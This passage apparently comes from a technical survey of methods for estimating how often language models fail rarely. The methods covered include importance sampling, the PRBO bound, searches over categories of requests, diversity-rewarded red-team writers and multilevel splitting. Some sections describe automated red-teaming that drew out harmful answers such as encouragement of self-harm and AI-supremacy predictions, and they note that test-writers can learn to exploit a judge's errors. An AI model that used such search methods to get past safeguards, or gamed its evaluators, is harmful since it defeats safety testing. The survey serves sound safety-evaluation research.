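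To calculate it, the tester draws answers from a proposal distribution that shows the behaviour more readily than the target model does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains that each answer's score is then corrected for how likely the answer is under the target compared with the proposal. A simple version of such a bound follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of logarithms. Let $s(y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$, above 0 and at most 1, and let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities of that answer under the target model and the proposal. If $r$ is the target model's average score on the prompt, then

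$$\ln r \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\ln s(y) + \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Suppose a bad answer has ten possible wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, so the true failure rate is one in 100,000. Each wording scores 1, so the first term is zero. If the proposal always produces the same wording, the bound is one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. If it produces all ten equally often, $p/q$ is 0.000001/0.1 for each, and the bound equals the true rate. A poor proposal makes the bound less informative, but only mistakes by the judge or chance in a small sample can push it above the true rate.

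The bound can guide training long before ordinary testing would find a failure. If a new prompt doubles the probability of every bad wording, the failure rate in this example rises to two in 100,000, and the bound doubles too. A thousand ordinary answers would probably show no failures for either prompt.

Transluce used the PRBO to train agents against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total. The agents found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The method requires the target model's probability of producing an answer that it did not write. A tester can calculate this probability from open weights but usually can't get it from a commercial service. The bound applies only to the prompts the agent wrote.

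By July 2026, Transluce's public catalogue *WeirdChat* (2026) listed more than 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour that automated methods had drawn out of leading open-weight models. Some are fairly harmless, such as making up a name for the user.

### Searching over categories of requests

A prompt that makes a model fail may work only in its exact wording, which users are unlikely to type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for categories of user requests, such as requests in Chinese that ask about family roles. Many people could send a request that fits such a category. If the model often fails on those requests, the category describes the failure mode.

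A failure in this work is a breach of a character specification, a list of principles for how an assistant should behave. The 12 principles come from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and include not being sexist, not supporting illegal behaviour and not implying that the assistant has a life history.

The method uses three helper models, all built on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. One writes categories, another writes requests that fit a category, and the third scores how badly an answer breaks a given principle. To train the first two, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million requests from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each one with ten attributes, such as its topic, tone or format. This work doesn't query the target model, and testers can reuse the results for every later target.

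To score a category, the system writes 16 requests that fit it, runs the target model once on each and averages the scores. Two algorithms search for high-scoring categories:

- **Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL)** trains the category writer, which gets a higher reward when its categories lead to worse answers. The request writer stays fixed, so the requests remain varied and natural.
- **Query-category iteration (QCI)** trains nothing during the search. It keeps the five requests with the worst answers so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what they have in common as a list of attributes. QCI then tries new requests that fit only some of those attributes, along with requests from random categories, and again keeps the worst five.

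In one case, the search found that GPT-4.1 Mini often recommends contraband when a user asks for a numbered list of prison survival tools with brief descriptions. QCI can remove the prison setting, the list format and the brief descriptions one at a time to determine which of them matter. Each run has 15 separate searches because a single search quickly converges on whatever it finds first.

Rahn and colleagues tested seven target models with black-box access. Three have published sizes: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion, of which 3 billion are active). The sizes of GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 are undisclosed.

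The comparison with random sampling covers only the first three models and GPT-4.1 Mini. Random sampling draws categories from the untrained category writer, and Rahn and colleagues liken this to simulating a deployment. Every method had 102,400 queries per run, enough to score 6,400 categories with 16 requests each. The table shows the score of the best category each method found, averaged over the four models. Higher scores mean worse breaches, and scores are comparable only within a row.

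| Principle | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not threatening humanity or advocating AI supremacy | 1.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Not supporting illegal behaviour | −2.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Not discriminating by religion | −1.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling for every model and principle. CRL scored best in seven of the twelve combinations and QCI in five, but QCI made faster progress with few queries.

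The scoring model learned from pairs of answers in which a judge had marked the worse breach. For illegal behaviour, the gap of 4.6 points between CRL and random sampling implies that the judge would pick the higher-scoring answer as worse about 99% of the time. The scores show that a targeted search finds much worse categories with the same number of queries. But they have no cut-off between a pass and a failure, so we can't tell from them how many queries it takes to find one failure, and we can't put them directly into the break-even formula.

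The comparison also allowed requests that openly ask for bad behaviour. In one run on abusive answers, QCI settled on requests that ask the model to insult the user. Rahn and colleagues found the more surprising categories in other runs, where a filter gave the lowest score to any request that asked for the behaviour too directly. The table therefore doesn't show how much faster the algorithms find failures on innocent requests, which a developer is least likely to foresee.

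In one of the filtered results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology. It made such predictions much less often in other languages and formats. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood when asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival. That breaks the principle about life history, although a user who wants a chatty essay may be happy with a first-person narrator.

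CRL's best categories can be very narrow. It tends to add attributes as it learns, sometimes ten or more, which makes the model give the bad answer more consistently but makes the category rarer in real use. If one request in 100,000 fits a category and the model fails on a third of those, a service with a million requests a day will have about three failures a day. If a few more attributes raise the failure rate in the category to 90% but only one request in ten million still fits, the service will have one failure about every 11 days. QCI limits the number of attributes, so its categories are usually broader.

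Both algorithms need a new run for each principle and each target model. For GPT-6 Astra with 1,000-token answers, a run of 102,400 queries would cost about $5,100, and one run for each of the 12 principles would cost about $61,000.

### Why trained writers repeat themselves

A model rewarded for writing tests that make the target model fail gets the same reward for the hundredth copy of a test as for the first. Suppose three kinds of test make the target fail 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. A test-writing model that maximises its average reward will write only the first kind, even though the second works nearly as well and may reveal a different problem.

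One remedy is a bonus for variety. If $R(x)$ is the reward for test $x$ and $\beta$ the weight on a standard measure of variety called entropy, the total is highest when the writer produces each test with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the writer in the example produces the three kinds 73%, 27% and 0.02% of the time, and 87% of its tests cause failures. With $\beta$ at 1, the shares are 42%, 38% and 19%, and 71% of the tests cause failures. A strong bonus increases variety partly by bringing back tests that seldom cause failures. The Gopher experiments showed a similar trade-off.

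The break-even formula should therefore count new failures. If only one in 20 of the trained writer's failures is new, then $c_1$ in the opening example rises from 10 to 200, and training pays off after 125 new failures instead of 101. If only one in 100 is new, $c_1$ equals $c_0$ and the training never pays off. (This assumes that failures found without training are all new.)

Li and colleagues saw this repetition in their experiment on eliciting given passages. A prompt can get a model to write "over the lazy dog" by asking it to repeat the phrase or by beginning the familiar sentence about the quick brown fox. Asking the model to repeat the phrase works well, so some investigator models rarely tried anything else. Preference training made the wanted passages more probable but cut the entropy of the prompts from 0.90 to 0.40.

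They solved this by training several investigators in turn, penalizing each for prompts that the earlier ones would likely have written. The second investigator could no longer benefit from repetition and learned to supply background facts instead. A mixture of four investigators had an entropy of 1.43. On average, its prompts worked less well than the first investigator's, but its best prompt for each passage worked better. Variety also helped with the misconceptions. The 75 prompts from three investigators brought out 93% of them, compared with about 85% for the best set of 25, though some of that gain must come from having three times as many tries.

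At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried to reward variety directly. They first used a language model to produce thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no criterion for success. They then trained a test-writing model to make several attempts at each goal, with a reward for attempts that differed from the earlier ones:

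$$R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t}\, \text{sim}(x_t, x_{\text{new}})$$

$\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the new test and an earlier one. The writer could earn this reward by changing the subject while keeping the same approach, so one version removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared only the rest, which was roughly the style. The researchers multiplied the rewards for success, variety and brevity, which kept the writer from neglecting one to do well on the others.

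The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the test-writing model was about the size of GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model. The method needs only black-box access. In the test below, an attempt succeeded if an automatic moderation program flagged the answer as unsafe. Each trained writer made ten attempts at each of 654 new goals, for a total of 6,540 queries per writer. On both measures of variety, zero means all the tests are alike.

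| Test-writing model | Success | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for unsafe answers only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Given varied goals and rewarded for new attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

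Varied goals and the reward for new attempts restored much of the lost variety, with a modest drop in success. But the results differed a lot between training runs, and the scores for variety can be misleading. Beutel and colleagues found that tests from the method in the third row still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

The writer models' inputs also mostly failed to produce the specific answers requested. When only answers that met the specific criterion counted, success fell to 15% for the writer with varied goals and to 3% for those with a reward for new attempts. Getting some unsafe answer that satisfied the moderation program was easier than getting the one requested. A second test, of whether GPT-4 Turbo would follow irrelevant instructions in material it was reading, measured success only by the specific criterion. The trained writers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared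 with 2% for the untrained one.

With any automatic judge, the test-writing model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem. The model earns the same reward for an input that makes the judge wrongly flag a good answer as for one that makes the target model fail. Thousands of training queries give it many chances to find the judge's mistakes, and once it has learned them, its measured success rate will be high even though few of the failures are real.

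## Measuring a failure rate too low to count

Adaptive searches and trained test-writing models find failures but distort estimates of how often they occur. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure less weight the more that distribution over-represents its input. This works when failures are rare because few inputs cause them. If the failure is instead a bad answer that a single prompt rarely produces, the tester needs to reweight answers rather than inputs.

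### How the weights remove the bias

As before, $D(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ and $r(x)$ the chance that the model fails on it. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of drawing $x$ from the proposal distribution, multiplying and dividing by it leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x D(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,r(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from $Q$, in which a failure on $x$ counts as $D(x)/Q(x)$ instead of 1. If the tester draws $n$ inputs from $Q$ and writes $f_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

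$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,f_i$$

In the earlier example of invented refunds, one message in 10,000 belongs to the group that causes the failure. Suppose every message in the group causes it and no other message does. A tester who draws half of 1,000 test messages from this group will see about 500 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000.

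The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) for any $Q$ that gives some chance to every input that can fail. But the tester has to know the ratio $D(x)/Q(x)$, which is easy when a template generates the inputs. For real messages this is a serious obstacle, because nobody knows how likely a user is to send a particular one.

One way around this is to let a language model define the stated distribution, since its log-probabilities give $D(x)$ for any text. A tester could then use a model trained to write tests as the proposal and the same model before that training as the reference. But the weight for each text is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the trained model gives each token of a 20-token question half its original probability, the weight is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

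### How a poor proposal ruins the estimate

Suppose two kinds of message always make a model fail, and each makes up one message in a thousand. The true failure rate is 0.2%. The tester knows about only one kind and uses a proposal that draws it half the time but draws the other once in a million draws.

With 10,000 queries, there is a 99% chance that the unknown kind of failure never comes up. The estimate is then about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a standard error of only 0.001%. In the other 1% of cases, one failure with a weight of 1,000 typically raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average 0.2%, the true rate, so the method is unbiased, but no single run gives a useful answer.

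*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is about rare answers to a fixed prompt, calls this problem under-coverage. It is hard to notice because the tester sees thousands of failures and a narrow margin of error.

A common safeguard, known as defensive sampling, is to mix the original distribution back in:

$$\tilde Q(x) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(x) + \lambda\,D(x)$$

No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the tester should see about five failures of the unknown kind in 10,000 queries, each with a weight of 2. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the tester should see about one, with a weight of 10, and has a 36% chance of seeing none. Even with the worst possible proposal, the tester needs at most about $1/\lambda$ times as many queries as with ordinary sampling.

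### Arithmetic problems with one bad number

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, learned a proposal from the target model's own failures. They used nine templates for school arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 versions. In one template, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of those are blue. The model has to say how many blue golf balls there are. The names, objects and numbers vary independently, and every version is equally likely, so $D$ is known exactly.

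The three target models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting (about 20 billion), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size undisclosed). The method needs only black-box access.

Failures were concentrated on particular input values. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on the juggling template had 2/7 as the fraction of blue balls, one of 31 possible fractions. In one wrong answer, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a recipe template, 86% of Qwen's failures involved 1 cup of water. Qwen tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. On a template about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 hectares or square yards.

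Kim and colleagues learned the proposal with the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for simulating rare events:

1. Draw $N$ problems from the current proposal, which at first is the original distribution. $N$ ranged from 500 to 100,000.
2. Have the target model answer each problem $K$ times and take the most common answer. The problem counts as a failure if that answer is wrong or there is a tie.
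3. For each slot, work out what share of the failures had each value, using the importance weights.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares, and return to step 1. Stop after ten rounds.
5. Mix in the original distribution, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and calculate the failure rate from as many as a million problems. Problems from the earlier rounds count towards this total.

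If $w_n$ is the importance weight of problem $n$, the share in step 3 for value $j$ of slot $i$ is

$$Q'_i(j) = \frac{\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{failures}} w_n\,\mathbf{1}[\text{slot } i \text{ of problem } n \text{ is } j]}{\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{failures}} w_n}$$

For example, the fraction 2/7 starts with a probability of 1/31, or about 3%. If it accounts for 82% of the failures, its probability rises to 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten. The weights are needed because the proposal finds more failures with 2/7 simply by drawing it more often. Without them, each round would exaggerate the pattern further.

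Treating the slots separately keeps the proposal easy to learn, but it can waste queries. If a model fails on 2/7 with 168 balls and on 3/5 with 90 balls, the proposal will also often draw 2/7 with 90 balls and 3/5 with 168.

Kim and colleagues compared how many problems are needed to reach the same precision with and without the learned proposal. The table gives some of their results with $\lambda$ at 0.1. A saving of 1 means that both methods need the same number of problems.

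| Target model and template | Answers per problem | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.59% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 |
| gpt-oss-20b, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shark and remoras | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 |
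| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shark and remoras | 16 | 0.061% | 16 |

Most savings were more than twofold, but only the harvest template came near 156. The lowest across all settings was 0.95, slightly worse than ordinary sampling.

### Why the savings vary so much

The savings depend on how often the bad inputs fail, as well as on how many of the failures they cause. The number of queries needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of one weighted result:

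$$\sum_x \frac{D(x)^2\,r(x)}{Q(x)} - P_{\text{fail}}^2$$

Suppose a slot has ten equally likely values, and one of them causes 82% of the failures but itself fails only 0.82% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.1%, and the other nine values fail 0.02% of the time. If the bad value gets a share $s$ of the samples, the sum in the formula is

$$\frac{0.1^2 \times 0.0082}{s} + \frac{0.9^2 \times 0.0002}{1-s}$$

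This is smallest, at 0.00047, when $s$ is about 42%. Ordinary sampling gives 0.001, so the best reweighting only roughly halves that. More than 99% of the samples with the bad value still pass, and the tester can't neglect the other nine values, because they cause 18% of the failures.

Now suppose a slot has a thousand equally likely values, and one always fails while the rest never do. The overall rate is again 0.1%. With half of the samples on the bad value, the variance is

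$$\frac{0.001^2 \times 1}{0.5} - 0.001^2 = 0.000001$$

Ordinary sampling has a variance of 0.000999, so the saving is about 1,000-fold.

Gemini's harvest problems with 16 answers come much closer to the second case. The paper's concentration figures imply that about 99% of the failures had the same field size, and about 99% had the same value, out of 60 possible, for the number of fruits per hectare or square yard. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the multiplication 35 × 43. Only one problem in 540 contains it, and the overall failure rate implies that the model failed about half of those problems.

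The juggling problems are more like the first case. If the fraction 2/7 caused 82% of the failures and the overall failure rate was 0.034%, problems with that fraction failed only about 0.9% of the time. The best reweighting of this slot alone would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of three. The reported factor of 4.5 is somewhat higher, presumably because the proposal also learned from the other slots.

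The same arithmetic explains why drawing more answers per problem raised the savings. A majority vote removes most occasional slips and leaves the problems that the model gets wrong nearly every time. But the vote's failure rate differs from that of a single answer, which is what a user who asks once gets. Qwen's majority-vote failure rate on the remora problems fell from 0.15% with 4 answers per problem to 0.061% with 16.

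The formula also shows a weakness in the method's target. Kim and colleagues aim for a proposal that draws each input in proportion to the failures it causes, which is the best choice when every input either always fails or always passes. In the example with ten values, this proposal would put 82% of the samples on the bad value and give exactly the same variance as ordinary sampling. In practice the method stops well short of its target. Each round moves the proposal only a tenth of the way, so the original distribution still makes up 35% of each slot's proposal after ten rounds, even before the final mixing.

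### What the 156-fold saving cost

The savings are in the number of problems sampled. A problem with 16 answers takes 16 queries with or without the learned proposal. The 156-fold figure is for a very precise estimate, with a relative error of 0.32%. By the usual sample-size formula, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million problems to reach that precision. Dividing by 156 leaves about 660,000 problems, or more than 10 million queries.

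To reach a relative error of 10%, ordinary sampling would need about 105,000 problems. The smallest learning phase in the experiments, ten rounds of 500, already uses 5,000, so the number of problems could fall by a factor of at most about 21.

The harvest template has only 81,000 different problems, so a tester could run them all. Kim and colleagues ran their templates in full and stored 16 to 40 answers per problem. They then simulated the tests by drawing from the stored answers, which let them check the method against a known rate. A learned proposal would be more useful for a set of inputs too large to run in full.

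The measured rates were higher than the paper's title suggests. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues estimated was 17 in 100,000, and they left out pairs of models and templates with no failures in the stored answers. The method updates its proposal only from failures, so a round without any leaves the proposal unchanged. At a rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 500 problems would have a 95% chance of finding no failures.

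Kim and colleagues list other limits. The method may not help when the tester draws only one answer per problem, or when failures are spread out, as they tend to be for a model that is weak at the task. They also used small target models, because larger ones would have cost too much to run.

Even so, the estimates revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On the remora problems with 16 answers, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

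### Reaching a rare failure in steps

A graded score lets a tester make progress before the first failure appears. Adaptive multilevel splitting, and the closely related subset simulation, turn one very small probability into a product of larger ones. If $S$ is the score, $\tau$ the cut-off for a failure, and $L_1 < L_2 < \cdots < L_m = \tau$ a series of rising thresholds, then

$$P(S \ge \tau) = P(S \ge L_1) \prod_{k=2}^{m} P(S \ge L_k \mid S \ge L_{k-1})$$

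For example, suppose a failure is an answer longer than some very high cut-off, and the score is the answer's length. The tester runs 1,000 random inputs, keeps the 100 with the longest answers and sets the first threshold at the length of the shortest of those answers. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 inputs, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the threshold, until there are 1,000 inputs again. The top 100 of these set the next threshold. If it takes five such steps to reach the cut-off, the failure rate is about $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

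*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes roughly 100,000 runs with subset simulation, at 20,000 runs per level. Ordinary sampling would take 10 million runs for a relative error of 10%. The number of runs in subset simulation grows with the number of levels, and a failure ten times rarer needs only one more level.

These savings depend on a score that rises as a failure gets closer and on changes small enough to keep the score from falling back, neither of which is easy to get with text.

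In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) get around the lack of small steps by changing a short list of random numbers. A fixed formula turns the numbers into points in the embedding space of a separate open model, and the nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. The target model, which can be any model with black-box access, then answers by greedy sampling.

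They applied this method to ten open-weight models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose sizes are undisclosed. They looked for overlong answers in all twelve models and for repetitive answers in only the open-weight ones. Both failures can naturally be scored by degree. The method produced severe cases in every model, with as few as 200 queries. An estimate from so few queries is necessarily rough, because even a single level with 100 independent runs and a 10% pass rate has a relative error of 30%.

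This is the closest anyone has come to applying splitting over inputs to today's largest models. But the prompts are strings of tokens picked by a formula, and the rates change when a different open model supplies the embeddings. Eshra and colleagues present the rates as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see these failures.

Splitting can also work on partly written answers to a fixed prompt, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

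### The probability of a single token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a simpler version of the problem, which they called low probability estimation. The tester draws each token of the input independently, for instance from a list of English words or fragments of Python code, and the model chooses its most probable next token. The task is to estimate how often the model will choose one particular token.

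The researchers used three models with one, two and four layers. The models' dimensions imply about 50 to 60 million parameters each, less than a thousandth the size of a hundred-billion-parameter model. For each of eight input distributions, the researchers ran 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the tokens' true rates, and chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

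Two of the methods use importance sampling and need white-box access for the gradients. One estimates how much each input token raises the target token's score, and draws the helpful tokens more often at every position independently. The other moves through the space of inputs by changing one token at a time, and settles into a proposal of the form

$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for target token $t$ and $T$ controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. This random walk can pick up combinations of tokens, such as a pair that has an effect only when both are present.

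The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, need no input that produces the target token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each of $n$ recorded activations from the end of the model into two parts. If the parts are independent, any first part could have occurred with any second part, so $n$ activations yield $n^2$ combinations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 activations.

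Wu and Hilton report average squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into typical factors of error. A value of 5 means an estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
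| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was more accurate on all three models. The version with independent tokens got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Importance sampling also needs new runs for each target token, whereas QLD can use the same 65,536 runs for all of them.

A factor of five is a useful result when the rates span four orders of magnitude, but the setting is very artificial, because a developer worried about one particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest that a broader failure could be reduced to a single token by having a second model read the answer and end its verdict with "YES" or "NO". They didn't test this, and it would require estimating a rare event across two models and a long text.

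The two researchers are still more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a seemingly random number. No feasible search could find an input that produces a chosen number, but we can easily estimate that number's probability by treating the output as random.

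ARC hopes that analyzing a model's internal workings could yield such estimates for real failures. So far the evidence comes from much simpler systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that uses no samples and beats random sampling, but on wide, simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

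Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring their errors, and the choice of rule can change which method wins. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, and importance sampling gives zero whenever it finds no failure. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. The adjustment turned each zero into a small positive number, but a tester in practice wouldn't know the true rates needed to fit the formula.

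Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that needs no such adjustment:

$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, the loss penalizes tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates about equally, and when $\alpha$ is 2, it closely matches the Itakura–Saito loss.

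They also applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the same three small models. Their version changes activations at the end of the model instead of words in the input, so the steps can be arbitrarily small. The score measures how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest alternative, and the model picks the target once the score reaches zero. The method keeps about 40% of its 2,000 samples at each level, so estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. With 900 small moves per sample at each level, this requires about 40 million evaluations of the model's last step, plus 65,536 ordinary runs to learn what typical activations look like.

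At $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD beat splitting, because QLD tends to overestimate and this loss punishes underestimates more. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and without the fitted adjustment they lost much of the advantage they had in Wu and Hilton's comparison. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved its results.)

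Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor concerned about catastrophic failures may prefer a method that overestimates. But QLD's overestimates are largest for the rarest tokens, and nobody chose their size. Multiplying a less biased estimate by a stated safety factor would give similar protection, and readers could see how large the margin was.

Splitting also has a bias, because it samples from a statistical model of the activations that may not match the real ones. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu trace some of the method's worst underestimates to a mismatch between the modeled and real activations.

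The true rates in these comparisons are also uncertain. A token with a rate of one in a billion turns up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative error of 48%. Checking an estimator in the same way on a leading model such as GPT-6 Astra would cost about $11 million for each input distribution, at OpenAI's price for 4.3 billion answers of 50 tokens.

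## Rare bad answers to a single prompt, and forecasts for deployment

When a failure depends on chance rather than on the input, a model can give thousands of safe answers to the same prompt before it gives a harmful one. To measure how often such a failure occurs, the tester keeps the prompt fixed and studies the answers.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first did this by brute force. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and gave them to five open-weight models without any tricks to get past the safety training. Each model answered every request once with greedy sampling, then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

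| Model | Parameters | Requests failed with one greedy answer | Requests failed at least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who sent Llama 3.1 8B each request once would have seen 5 failures. After 3.13 million queries, about 232 requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

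The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so someone who sends one of them once may run very little risk. Errors by the judge could also inflate the figure. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all safe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge made fewer mistakes than that.

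Sampling more answers per request can also reverse a comparison between models. With few answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but beyond 1,000 answers it failed on more. Apparently, more requests carry a small risk of failure for Llama, which a test with few answers doesn't reveal.

### Sampling from an altered copy

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers to avoid drawing 10,000 of them for every prompt. They draw answers from an altered copy of the target model that fails more often, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The formula is the same as for inputs, with these two probabilities in place of $D(x)$ and $Q(x)$.

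One of their experiments tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one prompt, the user calls nine-to-five working hours outdated and asks whether the model agrees. Suppose the model gives a fawning answer one time in 10,000 and the copy does so one time in five. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be fawning. The weights of these fawning answers average 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000.

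If all 100 weights were equal, the relative error would be about 9%, and ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match it, so the saving would be 2,500-fold. Real weights are far from equal, so the saving that Angell and colleagues report is 10- to 20-fold. The original may almost never write some of the fawning answers that the copy writes often, while others may be nearly as likely under both.

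A copy that fails more often isn't always better. As its answers become less like the original's, a few of them get most of the weight in the estimate, making it less precise. Angell and colleagues compared many candidate copies on a tenth of the requests, using the cross-entropy method that Kim and colleagues applied to arithmetic templates, and kept the one expected to give the most precise estimates.

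For sycophancy and for hallucination (making up facts), they used 20 leading questions each, with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the targets. One of the hallucination questions asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. Reweighting was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions.

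The 10- to 20-fold saving means that estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. But the brute-force estimates are rough for rare failures. A measured rate of one in 1,000 rests on ten failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. A measured rate of one in 10,000 rests on only one failure. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found no failures. Some of the reweighted estimates were as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 answers.

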